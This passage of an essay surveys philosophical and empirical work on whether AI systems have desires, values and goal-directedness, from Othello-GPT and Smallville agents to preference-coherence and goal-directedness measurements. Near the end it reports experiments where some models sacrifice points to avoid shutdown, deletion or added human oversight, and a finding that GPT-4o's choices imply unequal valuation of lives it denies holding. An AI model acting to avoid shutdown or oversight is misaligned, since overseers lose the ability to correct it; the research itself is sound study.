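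Realism about internal representations sets a stricter test than the intentional stance, because two systems could behave alike while only one had the right internal states. Shea points out in *Representation and Agency* that approaches based on patterns of behaviour need some coherence between the representations they attribute, while realism does not. A realist can therefore attribute two directly conflicting desires to a system if she finds both inside it. Someone who relies on patterns of behaviour has less reason to attribute any desires to the system if she finds too much conflict.

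For a language model, the internal states in question would be activations, the patterns of numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions from rival theories of representation:

- An internal state must carry information about the world.
- It must affect what the system does.
- Reasoning with it must follow familiar patterns of belief and desire.
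- Its structure must mirror the structure of what it represents.
- It must have arisen through a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

They argue that language models meet all five.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to produce legal moves, although its training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, so the activations must have contained information about the board.

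A probe alone doesn't show whether the model uses that information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Goldstein and Levinstein report that interpretability studies, which examine how networks work inside, have found this kind of dependence.

Othello-GPT only predicts legal Othello moves, yet it represents the board, which counts against any claim that representation requires broad intelligence. But a representation of the board is more like a belief than a desire. The model was trained to continue lists of legal moves, so there is no reason to expect it to represent winning as a goal. To find a desire, researchers would need to find a state that represents an outcome and steers the system towards it. If they changed that state to represent a different outcome, the system should start working towards the new outcome, using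 its information about the world.

### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument

*AI Wellbeing* argues that some existing systems already meet most of these tests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call these systems language agents, and their main examples are the Smallville characters. Each character records what it observes as sentences in a file. The program uses the language model to score memories for importance and select relevant ones. It also uses the model to draw broader conclusions about the character's values and relationships, and then to write a plan for the day. It adds both to the file, where they influence what the character does next.

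They then check this design against one theory at a time. A dispositionalist would note that the character who planned the Valentine's Day party was disposed to do things that would bring the party about, given what it had observed. An interpretationist would note that the goal of holding the party explains a long list of conversations that would otherwise be hard to explain.

For a representationalist, this case is unusually easy to inspect because the character's goals are English sentences in a file. The sentences have meaning, and they affect behaviour because the program passes them to the model for planning. Fodor thought that minds work in an inner "language of thought", and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these agents that language is English.

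They also consider functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. If everyday beliefs about the mind define that role, language agents are good candidates for having mental states, since their designers built them to fit those beliefs. If a scientific theory of human cognition defines it, the agents may not qualify because they work so differently from people.

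Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have desires according to most of the leading theories, though they don't think any single theory settles the matter. Someone who denies that these agents have desires must therefore reject all of those theories or add a condition. The agents they discuss ran on GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, which fell far short of human level on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. If the argument works, desires are possible far below human level.

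They make a narrower claim about ordinary chatbots, saying it isn't clear that a language model without memory and planning has stable enough desires to count as an agent. Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT itself has understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein take a middle position. They find strong evidence that chatbots represent the world, but leave open whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Experiments can help answer that question. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found a link between stated preferences and behaviour in some models, but the responses weren't consistent when the researchers varied the set-up.

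### Puppets, and the man who turns on radios

One objection is that the argument would give minds to too many things. A novelist can work out what each character would believe and want, and make the character act accordingly. The character's behaviour then perfectly fits those beliefs and desires, but the character doesn't really have them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond with the example of a marionette. However lifelike it looks, each of its movements comes from the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They propose that a thing lacks beliefs and desires of its own if someone else's thoughts about its behaviour explain everything it does. They think this excludes fictional characters, and also companies like Microsoft, because everything such a company does results from some employee's thoughts about what the company is doing.

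Language agents seem to meet the condition that no other mind controls what they do, since no programmer decided what the party planner would say to each neighbour. But the underlying language model works out what a person with a given biography would do, much as a novelist does. If Cappelen and Dever are right that the model has beliefs and intentions, it may be controlling the character like a puppet. The case for the character having desires is stronger if the model has no mind of its own. Either way, there might be desires somewhere in the system, but it would be unclear whether they belonged to the model or the character.

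According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2024) raised a different objection: he accepts that the Smallville characters are agents and represent their goals, but denies that representing a goal is enough for having a desire. The slides explain this with Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good in a radio being on. Something in him combines with his beliefs to produce the action, as a desire would, but it has no connection to anything he cares about.

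Butlin adds two conditions. First, the system must choose actions through practical reasoning, which counts as having gone wrong if the chosen action doesn't serve the goal. Training teaches a language model to predict text, so it is an open question whether it has also learned to reason towards goals or only imitates people who do. Second, the system's desires must form and change through processes that tend to make them fit together. In humans, frustration can push people to revise conflicting desires, and some desires fade as life changes. The Smallville characters fail this condition because their designers fixed their goals in advance, and they reflect on their memories but not on those goals.

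Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the related case of compulsions. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it reached that action by reasoning towards its basic goals, which would exclude drug cravings and mere habits. This criterion fits the invitations, which the character sent because it wanted a party. It fits the party less well, since a basic goal doesn't come from reasoning towards a further goal. Radioman could also reason very well about how to reach a radio on a high shelf.

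Butlin's second condition may be too strict, though. Radioman's urge is strange because it is isolated, and a desire can be well connected to others whatever its history. Someone born with a love of music that no experience could weaken would still love music. A better test of the party planner would be to give it a reason to cancel, such as a close friend falling ill. If it weighed the friend's illness against the party, the goal would be connected to its other concerns, but if it kept handing out invitations, it would look much more like Radioman.

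Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, also doubts that language agents have the beliefs and desires that the argument needs, citing both their behaviour and their design. The design might matter because a sentence in a file does not become a desire just by beginning with "You desire". If a character's file said that the character loved gardening, but the character never went near a garden, the sentence would have no effect on behaviour and Fodor's second condition would fail.

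Two other replies do not challenge this part of the argument. Fanciullo, in *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?*, argues that the leading theories of wellbeing do not imply that current systems have it, and Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, defends the view that wellbeing requires consciousness. Both could be right about wellbeing even if language agents have desires.

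The table compares how the theories treat four systems. The entries for dogs, and some for thermostats and chatbots, apply each theory's conditions to cases its defenders may not have discussed.

| Theory of desire | Thermostat | Dog | Chatbot | Language agent | Requires general capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's ascription | Yes, in a minimal sense | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpretationism, with Dennett's remedy | No, or barely | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
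| Dispositionalism without experience | Perhaps | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Hedonic theory | No | Yes, if it feels pleasure | Only if it feels pleasure | Only if it feels pleasure | No |
| Representationalism | No | Probably | Represents the world; desires disputed | Yes, though Bradley doubts it | No |
| Butlin's two conditions | No | Probably | Doubtful | Not the Smallville characters | No |

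## Is it agency, rather than general intelligence, that values require?

None of these theories requires general capability for desire, but several depend on how a system acts to bring about outcomes. That suggests an alternative to the threshold view, namely that a system has values once it has enough agency, even if its abilities are narrow. This view would explain why a dog has values and a thermostat doesn't. It also fits much of what Ruthenis wrote about planning, since he was describing how a system uses its abilities rather than how many it has.

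### Narrow agents and broad models

AlphaGo's policy network is the part of the Go program that proposes moves. It can do nothing else, but it can play well even without searching through future positions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that the network is purely reactive, taking in a position and putting out a move. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts its play well.

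A chatbot that answers questions about tax law, tides and sonnets has the opposite profile. It knows something about almost everything, but it stops after each answer and may not keep trying to bring about any outcome in the world. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2023 in which language models pursued no goal of their own in conversation and did not steer towards an outcome over several turns.

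A little extra software can give a language model more agency without teaching it anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that a language model alone can't form memories or carry out a long plan, but the Smallville characters, which are built on one, can do both. So generality and agency can vary separately, even if developers tend to increase them together.

General reasoning could still matter, because it changes what an agent can have goals about. A Go network can't want its opponent to enjoy the game if nothing in it represents opponents or enjoyment. General reasoning also helps an agent plan over longer periods. A mother who wants her daughter to become a doctor may have to save for ten years, and revise her plan when the daughter fails chemistry. Finally, general reasoning helps an agent choose between conflicting goals. A Go program has one aim, but a person who has promised to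 visit her mother and then hears that a friend is ill has to work out which matters more.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues cite a demanding list of criteria for agency from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which includes self-awareness, planning, coherence, flexibility and the scale of a system's goals. They describe this as a much stronger kind of agency than the one they define.

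None of these abilities obviously requires human-level general capability. A dog waits at the door for an owner who is miles away, and may leave the food on the table because it expects a scolding. But the abilities do suggest that agency alone isn't enough for values. The Go network makes choices only within Go, so it lacks the breadth that lets a dog's preferences guide it across many situations.

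### Agent or device?

To test claims about agency, researchers need a definition that they can apply to behaviour. Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" follows rules that link inputs to outputs, while an "agent" picks actions that serve some goal. The observer starts with equal odds, works out how probable the behaviour would be under each kind of explanation (averaging over many possible rules or goals), and applies Bayes' rule:

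P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

One experiment used a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and treated it as either a device or an agent. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allowed more than 100 trillion possible sets of rules. An agent wanted one of the balloons and usually moved towards it by a shortest route.

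When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation classified it as almost certainly a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that needed only 36, so an agent can be inefficient. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although an observer might have said it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that moved randomly was 92 percent likely to be a device.

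In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. Treating the triangle as a device explained this path better than treating it as an agent, unless the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal.

A thermostat is a borderline case on this approach. "If the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature", so neither is clearly the better explanation.

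Kenton and colleagues object that this method relies only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, but only by accident. They add that the method is of little use when a system makes just one yes-or-no choice, because the behaviour is too simple to explain more briefly by citing a goal.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

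Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe does not qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets prices to make a profit qualifies, because it would charge different prices if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but 25 percent of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left. Heading right therefore gets the cheese 70 percent of the time, and heading left 30 percent. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time, those figures swap, and a mouse that learns this and starts heading left has adapted. It should also head left if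 the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 percent of the time.

Given enough experiments of this sort, their algorithms can identify which parts of a system are decisions and what those decisions aim at. The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for instance by playing many rounds, because otherwise a failure to adapt shows only that it didn't know.

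Under this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. For a network trained by reward, Kenton and colleagues similarly count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished network, since it no longer learns. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

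This makes AlphaGo's policy network a less certain example of a narrow agent. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would presumably play as before. A chess engine that searches ahead is a better example. If it is given a new rule for how knights move, its search will find different moves, though it still can't do anything except play chess.

Language models are harder to classify. A finished model's parameters no longer change, but it can still take in new information by reading. One could tell a model in the middle of a task that its "left" button now moves it right, and see whether it presses the other button. If it did, it would have adapted without retraining.

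### A score for pursuing a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is goal-directed with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function. For every level of success that a system could achieve, there is a most random way of achieving it, which assumes nothing about the system beyond its success. The score uses whichever of these patterns best predicts what the system actually does:

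Score = the highest average, over these patterns, of [ log(probability the pattern gives to the system's choice) − log(1/n) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the total for a system that makes several decisions is the sum over those decisions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a mouse can go towards the cheese or away from it, and goes towards it with probability p. The best-fitting pattern also goes towards the cheese with probability p, so the score is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 90 percent of the time, this is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) + 0.693, or about 0.37.

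| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues work through the 80 percent case themselves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this result could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

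A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating also scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options. Larger tasks allow higher scores, but only because they involve more choices or more options per choice. A thermostat that makes 1,000 correct choices could score 693 nats, while a Go player who makes 100 moves, with at most 361 options each time, could not score above 589.

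So a high score can't be sufficient for values unless thermostats have values. It may not be necessary either, since someone who values honesty but lies one time in ten would score only 0.37 per choice. The score also can't be used to determine whether an AI system has reached human-level agency, so people who forecast that serious problems will begin at that point need another scale.

The score measures evidence that a system is aiming at a target rather than reaching it by luck. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The best strategies for reaching it then scored lower, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident.

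They also prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal in short-term behaviour, without waiting years. But that behaviour may not show whether the system is pursuing the long-term goal or the short-term one.

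### Do language models use the abilities they have?

It would be uninformative to score a language model for pursuing its own text, because any fully predictable system gets the top score for producing exactly what it produces. Everitt and colleagues tested language models with a different measure, designed to separate trying from ability:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

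A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly. It scores 0 if it does no better than chance.

The models worked with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but every reading had a random error of around 10 percent. The researchers tested how well each model could measure by separately asking it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. A model would score 0.5 if its towers averaged 16 centimetres, random towers averaged 15 and the simulated builder's towers averaged 17.

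In other tasks the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions they also had to build the towers, while the simulation replaced about one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times in each setting. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block less often when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without taking any.

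Long conversations don't fully explain this. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation than when they did the whole task alone. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

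The scores also differed from ordinary skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower from a description, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the researchers were measuring something fairly stable.

A low score does not show that a model has no goals, since Everitt and colleagues measured only its pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might care little about the tower, or it might have a competing preference, perhaps like the aversion to tedium that Wang and colleagues found. The results date from March and April 2025, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because these often invented the simulation's replies.

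Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. They had it find its way to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. For each combination of grid size and number of walls, they made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

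The model chose the best available move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids, 79 percent on the largest, and 67 percent in full mazes. But rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout.

The researchers then added a key. When the model needed it to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys are worth having in games, and did not fully suppress this association. If they are right, a learned tendency to collect keys conflicted slightly with the assigned goal, and the model didn't always resolve the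 conflict well.

They also trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The map was blurry, but it usually placed the goal within about two squares of its true position. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map. Some of those matches could be luck, since there are only four moves and more than one can be correct. Still, many of the model's failures may come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to aim for the goal.

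Arghal and colleagues could not show that this map steers the model. They replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a run with a different goal location or starting point. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing the activations in every layer where the model reads the grid is close to giving it a different grid. They found signs of a goal inside the model, but not the causal evidence a representationalist would want.

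### Levels of agency

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) distinguish levels of agency by what a system can do with its own mental states. They ask which kinds of agency might give a system moral status even without consciousness, and look for more than the ability to learn and pursue goals.

An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse them on reflection, and a rational agent can also assess them rationally. A dog that goes to the door because it wants a walk is plausibly an intentional agent. A woman who wants to be free of her craving for a drug is a reflective agent. If she also works out that the craving depends on a false belief that the drug helps her sleep, she is a rational agent too.

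The reflective level is close to what Frankfurt required of persons, and Watson's judgements about what is worth pursuing are closer to the rational level. So people who disagree about whether dogs have values may agree about what dogs can do, and disagree only about which level values require.

These levels concern how a system handles its own aims, not how many subjects it understands. A program that only planned train timetables could in principle notice that its preference for punctuality conflicted with its concern for safety, and revise that preference. It would then be closer to rational agency than a chatbot that answers every question but never revises an aim. General reasoning helps most at the level of rational agency, but as with Watson's judgements, a system can have gaps in its reasoning and still qualify.

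### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that measuring a system's agency requires choices that the system doesn't settle. The observer has to decide where the system ends, which events count as its own actions, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. If any goal counts, a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The problem also arises mathematically, because if every outcome is equally good, every action is optimal, so any behaviour fits a goal of total indifference.

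Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They then imagine two mice that can watch each other. If the first walks away from the cheese, it might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the second can't tell which without guessing what the first believes about the second. Calculations that include such guesses quickly become too large to carry out.

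Looking inside a system doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, base their measure partly on a network's internals, but they still had to choose the examples. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to distinguish networks that had learned from sparse training signals from those that had learned from dense ones, and counted the first group as goal-directed.

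These are good objections to using a single number for how much of an agent something is, but they are weaker against claims about a particular goal in a particular setting. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet people measure it routinely. Once observers agree on the system, the goal and the environment, the result no longer depends on their choices. The comparison isn't perfect, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues leave even a precise definition of an agent's frame to later work.

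Experiments can also rule out some of the rival descriptions. If the mouse ignores a plastic block that looks like cheese, it wasn't after yellow objects. Some vagueness will remain, as it does with people. A friend who asks for coffee may not know whether she wants coffee in particular or just something hot, but that is no reason to doubt that she wants something.

Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a maze without cheese is more relevant to values. Under MacDermott and colleagues' definition, every mouse in that maze scores zero for pursuing cheese, because nothing it does can affect whether it gets any. A score of zero is reasonable for a measure of evidence, but a mouse doesn't stop liking cheese when there is none around. A value is supposed to persist in situations where it makes no difference, so a low score in one environment can't show that a system lacks the value.

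## Do language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable?

Researchers can ask a language model about hundreds of outcomes without having to produce any of them, and check whether its answers fit one consistent ranking. If such coherence is a sign of values, and values require human-level general capability, then coherence should appear only in models near that level.

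*Utility Engineering* tested this directly. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some were personal ("You receive a kayak"), and others concerned the world, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. They asked about each pair ten times in each order. They report testing 18 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, though their appendix lists 28 open models. Among the strongest were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

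### Completeness and transitivity

In decision theory, coherent preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that, for example, someone who prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to a parrot also prefers a horse to a parrot. If she preferred the parrot to the horse instead, her preferences would be circular. She might pay a dollar to swap the parrot for the kayak, another to swap the kayak for the horse, and a third to get the parrot back, ending up where she started but three dollars poorer.

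If someone's preferences have both properties, a utility function can represent them by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a plain ranking, only the order of the numbers matters, so giving the parrot, kayak and horse 1, 2 and 3 is the same as giving them 1, 2 and 300.

A forced choice can't test completeness directly, because the model has to pick a letter even if it has no view. The researchers used average confidence instead. If a model picks the same outcome in 18 of 20 answers, its confidence for that pair is 90 percent. Average confidence rose with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with a correlation of 0.87. But higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean more complete preferences. Someone indifferent between two identical mugs has a complete preference about them, but their confidence would be about 50 percent.

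Transitivity is easier to test. The researchers picked three outcomes at random and checked whether the model's preferences among them formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Deciding each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles. (The paper's own random baseline works out at about 33 percent, so its counting method probably differs a little.) Cycles became rarer as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.79 on a logarithmic scale. *Utility Engineering* reports that they fell below 1 percent in the largest models, but its figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5 percent, so that claim can't apply to every leading model. Both figures are far below chance.

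### The Thurstonian model

Models often choose one outcome most of the time rather than always, so a plain ranking can't describe their answers fully. The researchers used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average, along a bell curve. On each occasion, the outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins. The probability of choosing x over y is

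P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility (how far it spreads around the average), and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1.0, a kayak has an average utility of 0.2, and each utility has a variance of 0.32. The difference between the averages is 0.8, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.8. Their ratio is 1, so the probability of choosing the horse is Φ(1), or about 84 percent. If both variances were four times as large, the square root would be 1.6 and the probability would fall to Φ(0.5), or about 69 percent. The horse would still rank higher, but the choices would be less reliable.

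The researchers fitted 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, to a model's answers about 8,965 pairs, or about 7 percent of the 124,750 possible pairs. They then used these numbers to predict which outcome the model would prefer in pairs they had held back. This step matters because a formula with 1,000 adjustable numbers can fit a good deal of noise, which won't help it predict new answers.

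| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Correct predictions for new pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Circular preferences (converted from logarithms) | about 33% | about 2.5% |

(Random answers have a confidence above 50 percent because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly.) Across the models, the accuracy of these predictions correlated with MMLU scores at 0.76.

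The researchers also tested the models on gambles. If an agent's utilities obey the rules of expected utility, a gamble with a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. This test is harder because the sizes of the utilities have to be consistent as well as their order. The average error shrank as MMLU scores rose (a correlation of −0.87). The correlation was weaker (−0.68) when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of a future election.

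They also trained probes on some of the models to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations as it read the outcome's description. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with one billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. This is some evidence for the internal states that representationalists require, though probes alone can't establish that those states exist.

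### A gradual rise below human level

The results in *Utility Engineering* look more like a gradual increase in coherence than the sudden appearance that its phrase "emerges with scale" may suggest. Its plots cover MMLU scores from about 50 to 90 percent, and the researchers describe predictive accuracy as increasing steadily. A high correlation alone couldn't show that the increase is gradual, since a sharp step can also produce one.

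Judging by GPT-4's low score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, none of the models in the study was close to human level. The study therefore can't show what happens at that level, but most of the possible improvement on this measure came earlier. GPT-4o already scored 92 percent, which leaves at most eight points to gain. If a coherent ranking is enough for values, the developmental claim is false.

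It is less clear that capability itself makes preferences more coherent. A small model that doesn't understand what it means for the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates will answer questions about it more or less at random. A larger model might answer more consistently because it understands the options better, without having stronger inclinations. The test format could also contribute to the correlation, since MMLU and the preference test both require a model to pick a letter, and a model that handles multiple-choice questions badly will do poorly on both.

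Wang and colleagues found that stronger models had fewer circular preferences. This provides some independent support, because they used different models and different kinds of choice, but the same doubts about comprehension apply.

### What averaging over option order can hide

Asking a model about each pair of options in both orders prevents a bias toward the answer labeled "A" from being mistaken for a preference for the option itself. But combining the two sets of answers can also remove evidence of inconsistency.

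A model that always picks the first option listed can appear to have circular preferences. Asked to choose between a horse and a kayak, then a kayak and a parrot, then a parrot and a horse, it picks the horse, the kayak and the parrot. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers makes every pair a tie. The averaged results are then consistent, even though option order decided every answer.

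Averaging can also hide a partial effect of option order. Suppose a model picks the horse every time when it is option A, but only 40 percent of the time when it is option B. The average is 70 percent, so the accuracy test counts this as a preference for the horse, even though the model usually picks the kayak when the horse is option B.

*Utility Engineering* defends averaging over both orders of the options with an example. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. It always took the money when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 and expressed this by picking A. Across many models, utilities also predicted choices better when the researchers averaged over both orders, which they take as strong evidence for this explanation.

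A simpler explanation fits the same answers. GPT-4o might have a slight bias towards option A that affects its choice only when two outcomes are close in value. The bias would then determine the choice at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000, without the model using the letter to express anything. Averaging would still improve the predictions by cancelling the bias, so the improvement doesn't favor either explanation. Under both explanations, though, GPT-4o has a real preference between the car and a sum much larger or smaller than its value, so order effects don't show that the model has no preferences.

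The example raises a subtler problem as well. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it might also be indifferent between $4,000 and the car. But it would presumably rather have $4,000 than $3,000. No utility function can give the car the same number as both sums when one sum has a higher number than the other. For a strict utility function to exist, indifference has to be transitive too. The Thurstonian model can accommodate such answers by giving the car a large variance, so a good fit shows something weaker than perfect coherence. (People often fail this strict test as well, since they may be unable to rank a holiday against two prices that they can easily rank against each other.)

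It would help to report how often the preferred outcome changes with the order of the options, as well as the fit of the averaged answers. The researchers do say that such changes become rare in larger models, which supports their main conclusion better than the averaged figures do.

### Changes of wording

The researchers also translated the questions and outcomes from English into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced A and B with other labels, and placed the question after a long software task. The average utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. But they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show whether rankings also become more robust as models improve. Many pairs of outcomes with similar utilities could also swap order without lowering the overall correlation much.

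Other evidence is less favourable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the cultural values language models expressed were highly unstable when the question format changed.

Even a robust ranking may support weaker conclusions than it seems to. *Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers got this figure by describing different numbers of lives in each country and fitting a curve in which utility grows with the logarithm of the number. On this curve, a modest gap in utility becomes a large ratio of lives. For example, if adding one unit of utility takes about 2.7 times as many lives, a gap of 2.3 units implies a ratio of ten to one.

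The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. The researchers think the pattern of choices reveals an implicit preference that the denial conceals. They may be right, but GPT-4o had to choose and couldn't answer that the lives were equally valuable. Someone who rejects both options but has to pick one may rely on a faint association that she would never otherwise act on.

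### Trading points against threats

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether models would give up something they had reason to want to avoid something they might dislike. Each model played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points, and it was told that its goal was to maximise its points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brought a threat to the model: less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The threat level ranged from 0 (no threat) to 10. In a sixth scenario, choosing 2 earned the model free time.

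A model that wanted points but disliked the idea of deletion might choose 3 when the threat was low and give up the extra points when it was high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, switching at about level 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points as soon as the threat of deletion rose above zero, but ignored the threat of shutdown at every level. (That might be a sensible distinction, since developers can reverse a shutdown.)

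The researchers tested eight models in all six scenarios, with 50 runs at each level. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, they found what they considered a coherent trade-off in only 5 (10.4 percent), a weak one in 17, and none in 26. The introduction gives 8.3 percent for coherent trade-offs, which would be four combinations, but the abstract and results both give five.

More capable models didn't always show more trade-offs. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed none, GPT-4o showed at least a weak one in all six scenarios, and GPT-5 did so in only three. Among Google's models, Gemini 1.5 Pro showed none and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed at least a weak one in all six. The researchers suggest that GPT-5's developers may have had different priorities in training. If so, training can make trade-offs less common even as general capability increases.

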